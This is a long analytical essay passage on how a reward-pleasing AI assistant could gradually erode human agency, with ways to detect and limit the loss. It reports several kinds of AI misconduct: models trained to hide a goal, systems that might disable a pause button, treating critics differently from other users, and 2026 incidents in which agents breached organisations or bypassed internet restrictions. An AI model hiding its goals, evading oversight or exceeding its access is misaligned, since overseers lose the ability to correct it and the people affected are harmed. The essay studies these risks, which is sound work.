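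Suppose that in the fifth year the company discovers the fault, explains everything to the singer and asks whether she would like to continue. She says yes. But she is judging the assistant by wants it gave her, so the assistant partly produced her answer. We can't reject all such consent, though. A man who accepts an invitation to join a choir and comes to love singing will also approve of the change afterwards, and we would normally take his word for it. The singer's answer counts for more if it could have come out differently, for example if she remembers what she used to enjoy and can leave without losing her bank account. It counts for more still if she has recently spent a few months back in a choir. Even then, she has consented only to the years to come, not to the first five.

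Suppose the public hasn't been told about the arrangement, but nearly everyone would endorse it if they knew. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they treat unconscious patients because they can't ask them, but the company can ask its users. It has little to lose by telling them if they would agree. A company that keeps quiet because it expects an outcry doesn't really believe they would. The hardest case is one in which knowing about the arrangement would spoil its benefit, as Asimov's Machines concluded it would for humanity. Even then, people could agree in general terms beforehand, as patients do when they join a drug trial knowing they may receive a placebo.

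De Brigard's results are another reason for caution about what people would endorse. Users already living with the assistant might approve of it mainly because they are used to it. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested checking for this bias by also considering a change in the opposite direction. Here that would mean asking people without an assistant whether they would like to start living as the singer does now. If both groups prefer to stay as they are, we learn little from either answer about which life is better. And even if nine people in ten sincerely approve, that doesn't resolve the complaint of the tenth, who wanted a choir and can no longer find enough people to sing with.

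Human control may not always be worth keeping. Bales leaves open whether some disempowerment would be desirable, and notes that it matters whether the people losing control are a democratic public or one cruel dictator. On a smaller scale, drivers lose some control when a car brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian, and corrupt officials lose some when software awards the permits. These people were using their control to harm others or had little use for it. The dictator's subjects would be happier under an unaccountable AI system that treated them well, but they would become free only if his power passed to them or came under some check.

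Bales argues that if a future society contained many AI systems whose interests mattered morally, it might be just for humans to have only a small say in it, but it wouldn't follow that we should want to create such a society while we still have the choice. Similarly, once millions of people love the life their assistants have given them, taking the assistants away could wrong them, even if they had good reason to refuse that life beforehand.

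## How the loss could be detected and limited

In the choir case, measures such as the options people still have, or how their lives compare with those of people who don't use the assistant, could help detect the loss. Satisfaction can't reveal it, because the fault raises the ratings and the assistant changes what people want.

### Counting the goals within reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by how many different goals she could reach if she wanted to. The measure doesn't depend on what she actually wants, so her contentment can't distort it. Heitzig and Potham designed it as an objective for AI systems, but researchers could also use it to detect a loss of agency.

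The calculation needs a model of the world that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. For every possible goal g, it works backwards from the end to find V(g), the probability that the person reaches g when she tries. It allows for the fact that she sometimes acts from habit and sometimes chooses badly. It also assumes that she plans cautiously, expecting the worst thing the AI system hasn't committed itself not to do. Her power, in bits, is then

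W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals. Setting the exponent ζ above 1 makes a reliable option count for more than a gamble. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching the chosen one has log₂ k bits. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham use in their experiment, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth nothing.

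Suppose the singer could have four goals for a Thursday. The probabilities in the table are invented, and ζ is again 2.

| | Choir | Italian class | Friends | Television | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.70 bits |
| Fifth year, choir gone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.69 bits |
| Everything still open, but habit decides half her evenings | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.59 bits |

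By the fifth year she has lost one bit, so her effective number of options has halved, while the assistant's ratings have gone up. The last row shows that a habit of accepting television every other week can reduce her effective number of options even more than losing the options themselves. A change in what she wants doesn't affect the result by itself, so if the analyst left this habit out of the model, the measure would show no loss in the third year, when she no longer wanted to sing but could still have gone to rehearsals.

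The result also depends on what counts as a separate goal. An analyst who listed a hundred television series separately would give her more than six bits for a streaming subscription alone. Nobody has a model detailed enough to calculate W for a real person's life. Heitzig and Potham tested their method in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. They rewarded a robot only for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

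Using the measure as a target creates new risks. Heitzig and Potham's analysis suggests that a system maximising human power might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals. It might disable its pause button if it calculated that its help was very valuable. It could also gain more power than the people it served, for example through research that only it could understand. Partly for such reasons, they make their robot favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest, and they ask others to look for flaws in the approach. They also suggest making the system plan as if it might at some point start acting at random or even reducing people's power. This could reduce dependence, because the system would then score higher by leaving people able to manage without it.

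### Testing how assistants answer

Testing the assistant is easier than modelling a person's life. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they expect to support agency. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the simulated users' messages and helped select 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for faults on a fixed list.

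| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information that matters | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out the one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, who has asked the model to make it | 39.2% |
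| Encourage learning | Helps the user work out an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall and averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to users, compared with 17.8% for xAI's, but they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Newer models weren't consistently better. Four of the latest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's scores fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. A company's models can therefore lose one of these behaviours between versions while improving in other ways. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current products.

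The marking seems reasonably sound. When 468 people marked 900 of the answers, o3 agreed with their average more closely than individual people agreed with the average of the others. The choice of the six behaviours is harder to judge. An experienced user may prefer a useful guess to another question, and some people want an AI companion. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore warn companies not to treat the scores as targets.

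The benchmark would catch an assistant that readily told the singer to leave her job. It would probably miss the fault in the choir case, because each test consists of one message and one answer, and no single answer in that case looks bad. Sharma and colleagues have published the prompts they used to rate real conversations, so other companies could repeat their study. To detect slow changes, a company would also have to link each consenting user's conversations over several years.

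### Measuring influence over society

A few researchers have tried to measure people's influence over collective decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from voting theory, where a coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the smallest ones, and who belongs to them.

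If a pension board of five people decides by majority, any of the ten groups of three can settle a question. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of those groups consists entirely of people. If they take a third, the AI systems can decide questions without the two remaining people, who can no longer decide anything by themselves. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. If that coalition had only one member, that member would be a dictator in the sense used in voting theory.

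AI can also gain influence without holding a seat. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and it is the closest of their three routes to the choir case. Suppose all five board members are people, but an AI system reduces 200 pension funds to a shortlist of three. Counting the seats would reveal nothing wrong, so an auditor would have to look at the 197 funds the board never saw and ask why the system left them out.

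Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests simpler warning signs, including how often people override the AI, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that companies and governments could run for each new model. The override rate is easy to record, but a change in it can be hard to interpret. If it falls from 20% to 5%, people may have stopped paying attention, or the advice may have improved. An organisation could find out which by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. This works for pension calculations, but not for decisions like how the singer spends her Thursdays, because planting an error there requires knowing how she ought to spend them.

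A wider index would have to cover the economy, culture and the state. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that another co-author was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called this very hard, because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something and working out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. An obvious statistic, such as the share of people with jobs, might turn out not to matter.

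Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose a different index, which would measure power among groups such as AI companies, governments and the public. The index is still only a concept, and they recommend that a panel of experts choose the indicators. They note that earlier attempts to measure power often reduced it to a single number or to resources such as money. Their index would cover power that someone actually exercises over others, so it could miss the power of the choir company, which could change the assistant's political advice tomorrow but hasn't.

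*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency with a single value from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand. The value does not show how influence is distributed among people, so a society ruled by a few humans could score well. A low value at one time also does not make the loss permanent, which requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. A pension board, for example, could choose its funds without AI once a year to see whether anyone still knows how.

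### Comparing people with and without the assistant

The most direct way to learn how the assistant affects people is to take it away from some of them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paying a random group of users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users spent more time with friends and family and watching television, and reported slightly higher wellbeing. Several weeks after they were free to return, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less, so their earlier use had been a poor guide to what they would choose after a break.

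Taking the assistant away from one person at a time can understate the effect, because that person's friends still have theirs. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted almost $60 on average to give up TikTok alone for four weeks, but would have paid almost $30 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up. Similarly, a singer who switches off her assistant for a month may find the evenings dull because the choir is gone and her friends are at home with their assistants.

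Comparing users with people who never adopted the assistant avoids the problem of withdrawal, but the two groups probably differed from the start. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing how much each group changes over time. If the share of evenings that users spend out falls from 30% to 27%, while for non-users it falls from 36% to 35%, the assistant may account for two of the three percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The comparison also misses any harm that both groups share. If the town choir folds, for example, users and non-users both lose it, so the comparison would show no effect from that loss.

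Researchers also need a record of what people wanted before the assistant could influence them. Boudreaux told RAND he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Psychologists use the same method to measure how much weight people give to advice. If the singer would have put 10% of her savings into shares, the assistant recommends 30%, and she settles on 25%, she has moved three quarters of the way towards the advice, a weight of 0.75. This gives a rough estimate of Oberman's influence coefficient for one kind of decision. A high weight may still be sensible if the advice is good.

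A trial could combine these methods. Researchers would recruit people who haven't used the assistant and ask each to list five things they hope to still be doing in a year, such as singing in a choir. A randomly chosen half would get the assistant immediately, and the rest would wait. After a year, interviewers who don't know who had the assistant would count how many of the five things each person had done in the past month.

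Suppose that people in the waiting group have kept up 3.0 aims on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the assistant lowers the average to 2.8. That is as if one user in five had given up an aim. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs

n = 15.7 × (1.2 / 0.2)² ≈ 565

people in each group, before allowing for dropouts. For an effect half as large, it would need about 2,260. These are small numbers for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

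The waiting group shows how many aims people abandon even without the assistant, since people often write down worthy aims they will never pursue. But a lower count among users doesn't prove harm, as some may have found something better to do. Researchers could ask half of the users to give up the assistant for three months. If their old aims recover, the assistant was probably suppressing those aims. With only about 280 people in each half, the smallest recovery the trial could reliably detect is 0.28 aims, which is more than the whole loss. If researchers measured everyone again just before the break, and the measurements before and after correlated at 0.7, a trial with about 290 people in each half could reliably detect a full recovery. If the aims don't recover, the result is ambiguous, because the users may have learned something about themselves or their wants may have adapted permanently.

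To measure harm that neighbours share, researchers would have to randomise whole towns. Suppose they follow 100 people in each town, and outcomes within a town are slightly correlated (0.02). The trial then needs about three times as many people as one that randomises individuals, or 17 towns with the assistant and 17 without. This is feasible for a new feature but hardly for a product that most of the country already uses, so the trial is best run early, before anyone has a reason to think it is needed.

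### Searching a model for a hidden goal

An auditor can examine the model instead of its users. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal was to produce whatever reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The researchers had invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They rewarded it for exploiting most of these quirks, and it also exploited others it hadn't been rewarded for. They also trained it not to reveal its goal.

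Three of the four teams succeeded. They could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. Their methods included one that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns people can label. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer can. This suggests that outside auditors may need much more access than companies usually give them, though a test with four teams and one model is too small to be conclusive.

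*AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to 56 models with planted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send messages and read the answers, especially those that use other models to generate varied questions. Some tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the agent. Models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, and additional training not to confess made models harder to audit.

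The planted goal in the 2025 exercise resembles the assistant's goal in the choir case, since both systems please their raters at users' expense. But the teams in the exercise had been asked to look for something concerning, and the answer was in the training data. In the choir case, an auditor with full access would find only that the assistant pursues high same-day ratings, which the company already knows. To recognise this as a fault, the auditor would need to test it against a separate standard. For example, she could collect 1,000 pairs of evenings that independent judges consider equally worthwhile, and count how often the reward model scores the easier one higher. An unbiased model should do so about half the time. The test would reveal the bias before release, if the judges don't share it.

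### Systems that stay uncertain about their goal

Finding a fault helps only if people can correct it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that AI systems should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, rather than pursue fixed goals. A system should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. Such a system has a reason to accept correction, because a person who tries to stop it gives it information about what she wants.

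Russell worked out the idea with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A system can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person decide. If the person knows the action's value to her, U, she allows the action only when U is positive. Letting her decide therefore has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than that of acting at once or doing nothing.

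Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to cancel the singer's choir membership. It estimates a 60% chance that she is tired of the choir and a 40% chance that she still loves it. Cancelling is worth 3 to her if she is tired of it and −4 if she still loves it, so cancelling without asking is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because she will refuse if she still loves the choir. Asking remains better even if she sometimes gives the wrong answer, as long as she does so less than 47% of the time.

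This protection depends on her answer carrying information about what is good for her. Suppose that after five years she accepts 95% of the assistant's proposals, whichever case is true. Judged by her original wants, asking is now worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, slightly less than cancelling without asking. The system may also misread her agreement. If it assumes that she answers wrongly only 5% of the time, her yes raises its probability that she is tired of the choir from 60% to 97%. Although the system asked permission, as Russell wanted, the probability should have stayed at 60%, because she was equally likely to say yes in either case.

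Russell knew that systems can change the people they learn from, and in his book he gives the example of algorithms that select content for clicks. A system could give extra weight to the aims people recorded before they used it, but this could hold them to wants they have outgrown. It could also consult people it hasn't influenced, though they may not know what the singer would enjoy. Oberman's caps and resets address a different part of the problem. They limit influence, which doesn't require the system to know what anyone wants.

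### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions. It applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble explains that the company need not intend the harm, which can build up over time. The European Commission's guidelines add that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it.

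The singer's savings plan might meet the standard for harm if the assistant's bias cost her a lot of money, but the loss of her choir probably would not. Suggesting rehearsals less often also probably doesn't count as a manipulative technique, since every suggestion is open and pleasant. A regulator would have to prove that she would have chosen differently without the assistant, which is almost impossible without a trial like the one above.

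The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant for planning evenings is in neither group. The Act does list systems intended to influence how people vote, but the choir company doesn't intend its assistant to do that.

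Even where the oversight rules apply, they only require that people be able to override the system. A company could comply by providing a stop button, even if nobody has wanted to press it for years.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of autonomy as a risk. It cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept its output without enough scrutiny. The report informs governments but does not bind them or recommend particular policies.

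### Auditors and regulators are users too

Many of these checks already rely on AI. One OpenAI model wrote the tests in HumanAgencyBench and another marked the answers, a Claude model rated the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study, and an AI agent investigates the models in AuditBench. The studies would have been far smaller without AI. But a judge with the same bias as the assistant will tend to rate its answers as reasonable. Sturgeon and colleagues compared four AI judges from three companies and found that they ranked the models in much the same order. This rules out a peculiarity of one judge, but all four could still share a bias.

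The officials who read the results are in a similar position. Suppose ten regulators examine the choir assistant separately, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the fault. The chance that at least one of them notices is 89%. If all ten instead rely on the same AI summary, and there is a 20% chance that it mentions the fault, that chance is still only 20%.

An agency could ask its staff to write down their conclusions before consulting an AI assistant, and have some of them work without one. It could also slip files with known faults into their work to check whether staff catch the faults. These precautions protect the staff's reasoning, but not their sense of what matters. An inspector who has used the assistant for five years might read that a third of the country's choirs have closed and see nothing to investigate. To guard against this, the agency could appoint some people who have never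 used the assistant, as long as it can still find any with the necessary training.

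## How plausible the whole sequence is

All five steps have to happen to produce a hidden dictator, so one regulator who sees nothing to investigate is far from enough. A sequence can be improbable even if each step is plausible.

### Five conditional probabilities

Write F for a fault in the goal, U for its staying unnoticed, D for the transfer of decisions, W for the adjustment of people's wants, and R for the loss of any practical way back. The probability of the whole sequence is

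P(F) × P(U | F) × P(D | F, U) × P(W | F, U, D) × P(R | F, U, D, W),

where the bar means "given". P(W | F, U, D), for example, is the chance that wants adjust among people who already leave their decisions to a system with an unnoticed fault. The figures in the table are invented. They concern one fault in one widely used assistant over twenty years.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Total if this step were certain |
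|---|---|---|
| The goal has a fault | 90% | 1.4% |
| Nobody who could fix it notices | 30% | 4.3% |
| Important decisions follow the system | 60% | 2.2% |
| People's wants adjust | 40% | 3.2% |
| Reversal passes out of reach | 20% | 6.5% |

The whole sequence has a probability of 1.3%, or about one in 77. Proving that every assistant has a faulty goal would raise this only to 1.4%, while proving that lost influence never returns would make it five times as high. People who disagree about the scenario should therefore spend little time debating whether goals are faulty.

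The total is also very sensitive to small differences of opinion. A sceptic who puts the five steps at 70%, 10%, 30%, 10% and 5% gets a total of 0.01%. Someone more worried, who puts them at 100%, 60%, 80%, 70% and 50%, gets 17%, which is 1,600 times as much. The evidence doesn't clearly rule out either set of figures.

The formula is valid whether or not the steps are independent, because each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. A common mistake is to estimate each step by itself and then multiply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against making the same mistake when combining the chances of avoiding extinction, the collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of agency, since these outcomes can share causes.

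The steps seem likely to share causes. If officials and journalists rely on the assistant, for instance, they are less likely to notice the fault and less able to manage without the assistant afterwards. Multiplying the steps' overall probabilities would then understate the chance of the whole sequence. Suppose the goal is certainly faulty, and society is equally likely to be attentive or complacent. Each of the other four steps independently has a 20% chance in an attentive society and an 80% chance in a complacent one. The chance of the whole sequence is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, which is 20.6%. Each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying four of these would give only 6.3%.

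Dependence between the steps can also lower the probability of the whole sequence. An assistant that manages pensions and advises voters attracts more auditors than one that plans evenings, so a fault may be less likely to stay hidden as people rely on the system for more decisions.

The calculation covers only one fault. If an assistant had twenty faults, each with an independent 1.3% chance of running the full course, the chance of at least one doing so would be 23%. The faults wouldn't be independent, because the same public would have to overlook them all, so the true figure would probably be between 1.3% and 23%.

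### The evidence for each step

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between mechanisms that researchers have observed, plausible extrapolations, and final outcomes, which are furthest from direct evidence. The five steps fall into similar groups.

| Step | Direct evidence | Models or simulations only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the goal | Approval and benefit came apart in the shopping experiment and in GPT-4o | Unlimited losses from an incomplete goal | |
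| Escape from notice | Faults have passed tests and gone unnoticed for days or months | Training that favours hiding errors from raters | A harmful fault that pleases users and stays hidden for years |
| Transfer of decisions | Some people ask an assistant to decide for them, or send its messages unchanged | Reliance that grows because it earns approval | A population that follows one system on important matters |
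| Adjustment of wants | Judgments and opinions shift after a short exchange | Lasting changes in preferences | An assistant that ends a long-held want, such as the wish to sing |
| Loss of a way back | Mixed findings on lost skill, possibly temporary | Loops that fix a false belief in a population | A society that could not go back |

The connections between steps have even less support than the steps themselves. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, had not first handed their decisions to the model, so their reactions provide little evidence about P(W | F, U, D). No study described here has followed the same people from one step to the next.

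A fault also has to be large enough to matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes a short proof that if a system's score for a plan never differs from the plan's true value by more than ε, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. In the choir case, the bonus for ease was 0.1 for a rehearsal and 0.6 for television. If the bonus always lies between these figures, subtracting 0.35 from every rating leaves an error of at most 0.25 and doesn't change which plan scores highest. The singer can therefore lose at most half a point on any evening.

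The proof that a small fault stays small applies only if the limit on the error holds for every plan the system could choose, and for everything of value in the plan. Same-day ratings don't cover the long-term value of a choir, so nobody can put a limit on the error over ten years.

### Losing influence and losing the way back

In the terms used in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, only the fifth step makes the loss of influence permanent. In the invented figures, the first four steps together have a probability of 6.5%, and all five have a probability of 1.3%. So in four out of five cases where the first four steps happen, people lose much of their influence but could still get it back. Those cases would be serious, but the word "dictator" suggests a more lasting loss.

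The same paper explains why some estimates of AI risk omit the scenario. An analyst might multiply the chance of a worldwide AI disaster by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. But the total risk is

P(disaster) × P(no recovery | disaster) + P(permanent loss without a disaster).

The hidden dictator belongs to the last term. Leaving that term out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

It is hard to tell whether a loss of influence is permanent while it is happening. Suppose the people of two countries have lost their influence, and each country starts with a 3% chance per year of recovering it. In the first country, the chance stays at 3%. It will almost certainly recover eventually, but there is a 22% chance that it won't have done so within fifty years. In the second, the chance shrinks by 15% a year as skills and institutions disappear, and the country has an 82% chance of never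 recovering. After ten years the two look similar, with a 74% and an 85% chance of not having recovered yet. To tell them apart, an observer would have to check whether the skills and institutions needed for recovery were disappearing, for example by counting the people who can still advise on pensions without AI.

### Time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay responding to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a gradual loss of human agency is easier to deal with than a takeover or a coup. A takeover or coup might be visible only when it is too late to stop, and whoever was behind it would fight back. With a gradual loss, people would understand the problem much better once it had begun, they could use powerful AI to help, and no hostile system would be sabotaging their efforts. The essay suggests leaving most of the work until the problem has begun.

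It also describes how a culture might correct itself. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing. This works for someone addicted to her phone, but less well for the singer, who sleeps well, has friends to dinner and would recommend her assistant to anyone. Kulveit replied more generally that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the standard by which people judge who is flourishing.

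The essay then makes its best case for the opposite view. Companies find that customers dislike AI systems that tell them unwelcome truths about where society is heading, so they offer fewer of them. A minority keeps using truthful systems and issues warnings, but other people take the warnings as attacks on their status. Those who worry most also start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks.

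The essay describes the whole sequence as more convincing than expected, but not a major threat. AI systems have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and that habit may carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful systems for their own use. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power, in a world that had solved the technical alignment problem, is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That estimate doesn't cover the choir assistant, which has a faulty goal but doesn't seek power. The essay treats this middle case as distinct and perhaps plausible.

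Slow change gives people more time, but their wants also adjust during that time. If the singer had lost her choir overnight, she would have missed it the next Thursday. The objection is weak unless something other than people's wants records the loss, as an account balance does for savings.

### How powerful the system must be

Some of the best-known arguments that AI could disempower humanity assume systems far more capable than people. Bales examines what would have to be true for an AI takeover to disempower humanity. He distinguishes three results: domination, where AI holds illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where it prevents them from building good lives; and disenfranchisement, where it takes away humanity's say in how civilisation develops.

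None of these follows from AI becoming powerful alone. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and the power to do more, but the patients gain too. To profit from controlling people, an AI system would need to be strong enough to overpower them but still need their work or be vulnerable to their resistance. Even then, trade might serve it better than force. Bales finds that the most radical outcomes are much more likely if AI systems have goals that span long periods and huge scales and can never be fully satisfied. He considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

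A same-day rating is a very narrow goal, and by Bales's reasoning a system with a narrow goal has little use for control over civilisation. But he was analysing AI systems that actively seize power, whereas people give the choir assistant its influence. His notes mention two possibilities closer to the assistant's case. Many systems with narrow goals might together deprive humanity of its say without any of them aiming to, and AI might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. He leaves the first for other work.

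Bales's argument therefore doesn't rule out the scenario, but it limits how bad the result is likely to be. The singer can still build a good life, so she is not incapacitated. Her assistant also has no evident reason to resist correction by a regulator, so the last step is harder to reach than with a system that defended its position.

### How society would react

People in these scenarios tend to be strangely passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises two accounts of gradual catastrophe for this, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the other by Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe feedback that makes a problem worse, such as economic losses that weaken governments, but give little weight to feedback that slows it down, such as protest. Jedlička describes several social processes that could change the outcome.

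People respond to what they believe a technology is doing. Similarly, customers who think a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the bank then fails even if it was sound. Workers also organise over new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising, but everyone whose income depends on AI might oppose them.

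Countries also differ in how tightly they control AI, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both the technology and what the public hears about it. Uneven spread could also help people detect the problem, because they could compare their lives with those in a neighbouring country that restricted assistants. They might notice, for example, that its choirs were full and ask why.

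At the personal level, Jedlička expects some people to become attached to AI systems, as children did within days to simple robots that offered them physical warmth. Jedlička expects others to feel that a system threatens their freedom and to try to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance.

Such processes could culminate in what Jedlička calls a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by the mere expectation of extremely advanced AI. People might halt or redirect AI development before the technology they fear arrives.

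Reactance and protest both require people to feel that they are losing something. The textile workers knew that their wages had fallen, and the writers knew what they stood to lose, but the singer has no such grievance. Attachment to the assistant would make the scenario more likely, and so would another process Jedlička describes, in which early choices become hard to undo. Britain chose its railway gauge by an Act of Parliament in 1846, and such a choice can bind people who had no part in it.

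Still, people could stop the assistant for reasons unrelated to choirs. If job losses led to strict limits on AI, the fault might disappear. This possibility seems the most damaging to the scenario because it doesn't require anyone to find the fault.

Jedlička does not claim that such a reaction is certain. He writes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them, and that unrest could strengthen the existing order if a government suppressed it. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they usually have in the past. His paper does not specify when each process would prevail, so it gives a reason to lower the estimate but does not show by how much.

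Readers of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* had a similar argument about kings. Kulveit pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in them. Another reader replied that kings had not lost their power quietly, since it took rebellions, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II. The reader added that some kings and aristocrats gave up power because the best writers of the day were commoners, who honestly persuaded them. That is closer to the choir case, except that those aristocrats had read an argument for the change.

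### Whether a capable system would know better

A system clever enough to keep hundreds of millions of people content would surely understand them well, so it might seem odd for it to understand the singer's moods but miss that she loved singing.

But an assistant can understand what someone wants without acting on it. A salesman on commission may know which television suits a customer and still recommend another. The assistants in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment could see which products met a customer's needs, but training on immediate ratings still taught them to mislead her. A system also doesn't need to understand people well to keep them content. A simple program that repeated whatever people had rated highly would gradually stop suggesting rehearsals.

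The objection is stronger if someone uses the system's understanding. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines companies setting millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, to work on alignment for years. A moderate fault might not last under that much effort. The systems would either be good enough to help repair it or bad enough to be dangerous in more familiar ways. The essay also considers systems that seek high scores but don't sabotage attempts to improve oversight, and expects that people would probably notice the problem.

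The company could, for instance, ask its assistant which of the singer's habits had changed most since she started using it, and which of those changes she would have objected to beforehand. An assistant with no reason to hide anything might answer accurately. But someone has to think to ask, and a company whose ratings are rising has little reason to. Someone must also decide whether her earlier objections still count, which better understanding can't settle. The scenario is therefore most plausible with moderately capable assistants or companies that aren't curious.

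### Who would notice

Rival companies would gain from exposing the fault, journalists look for such stories, and a few users are always dissatisfied. Even if only 1% of 1.2 billion users disliked their assistant's plans, 12 million people could complain. The same bias affects the singer's savings, where losses can be measured. An investigator who found that the assistant recommended unsuitable pensions because they were easy to accept might then examine its other advice.

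However, a system trained on approval may learn to treat critics differently. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model behaved well with most simulated users and badly only with those who rewarded bad behavior. An assistant might similarly offer demanding plans to people who complained about easy ones. A journalist who tested it would see good suggestions, and the remaining complaints would be about many different things.

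Some AI failures in 2026 went undiscovered for more than a month. An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in June, but OpenAI did not learn of this until August and reported it in September. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes incidents that occurred in misconfigured tests as early as April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, more than three months after the first.

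Other cases came to light much faster. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the training run, and the company had published an account by 25 September.

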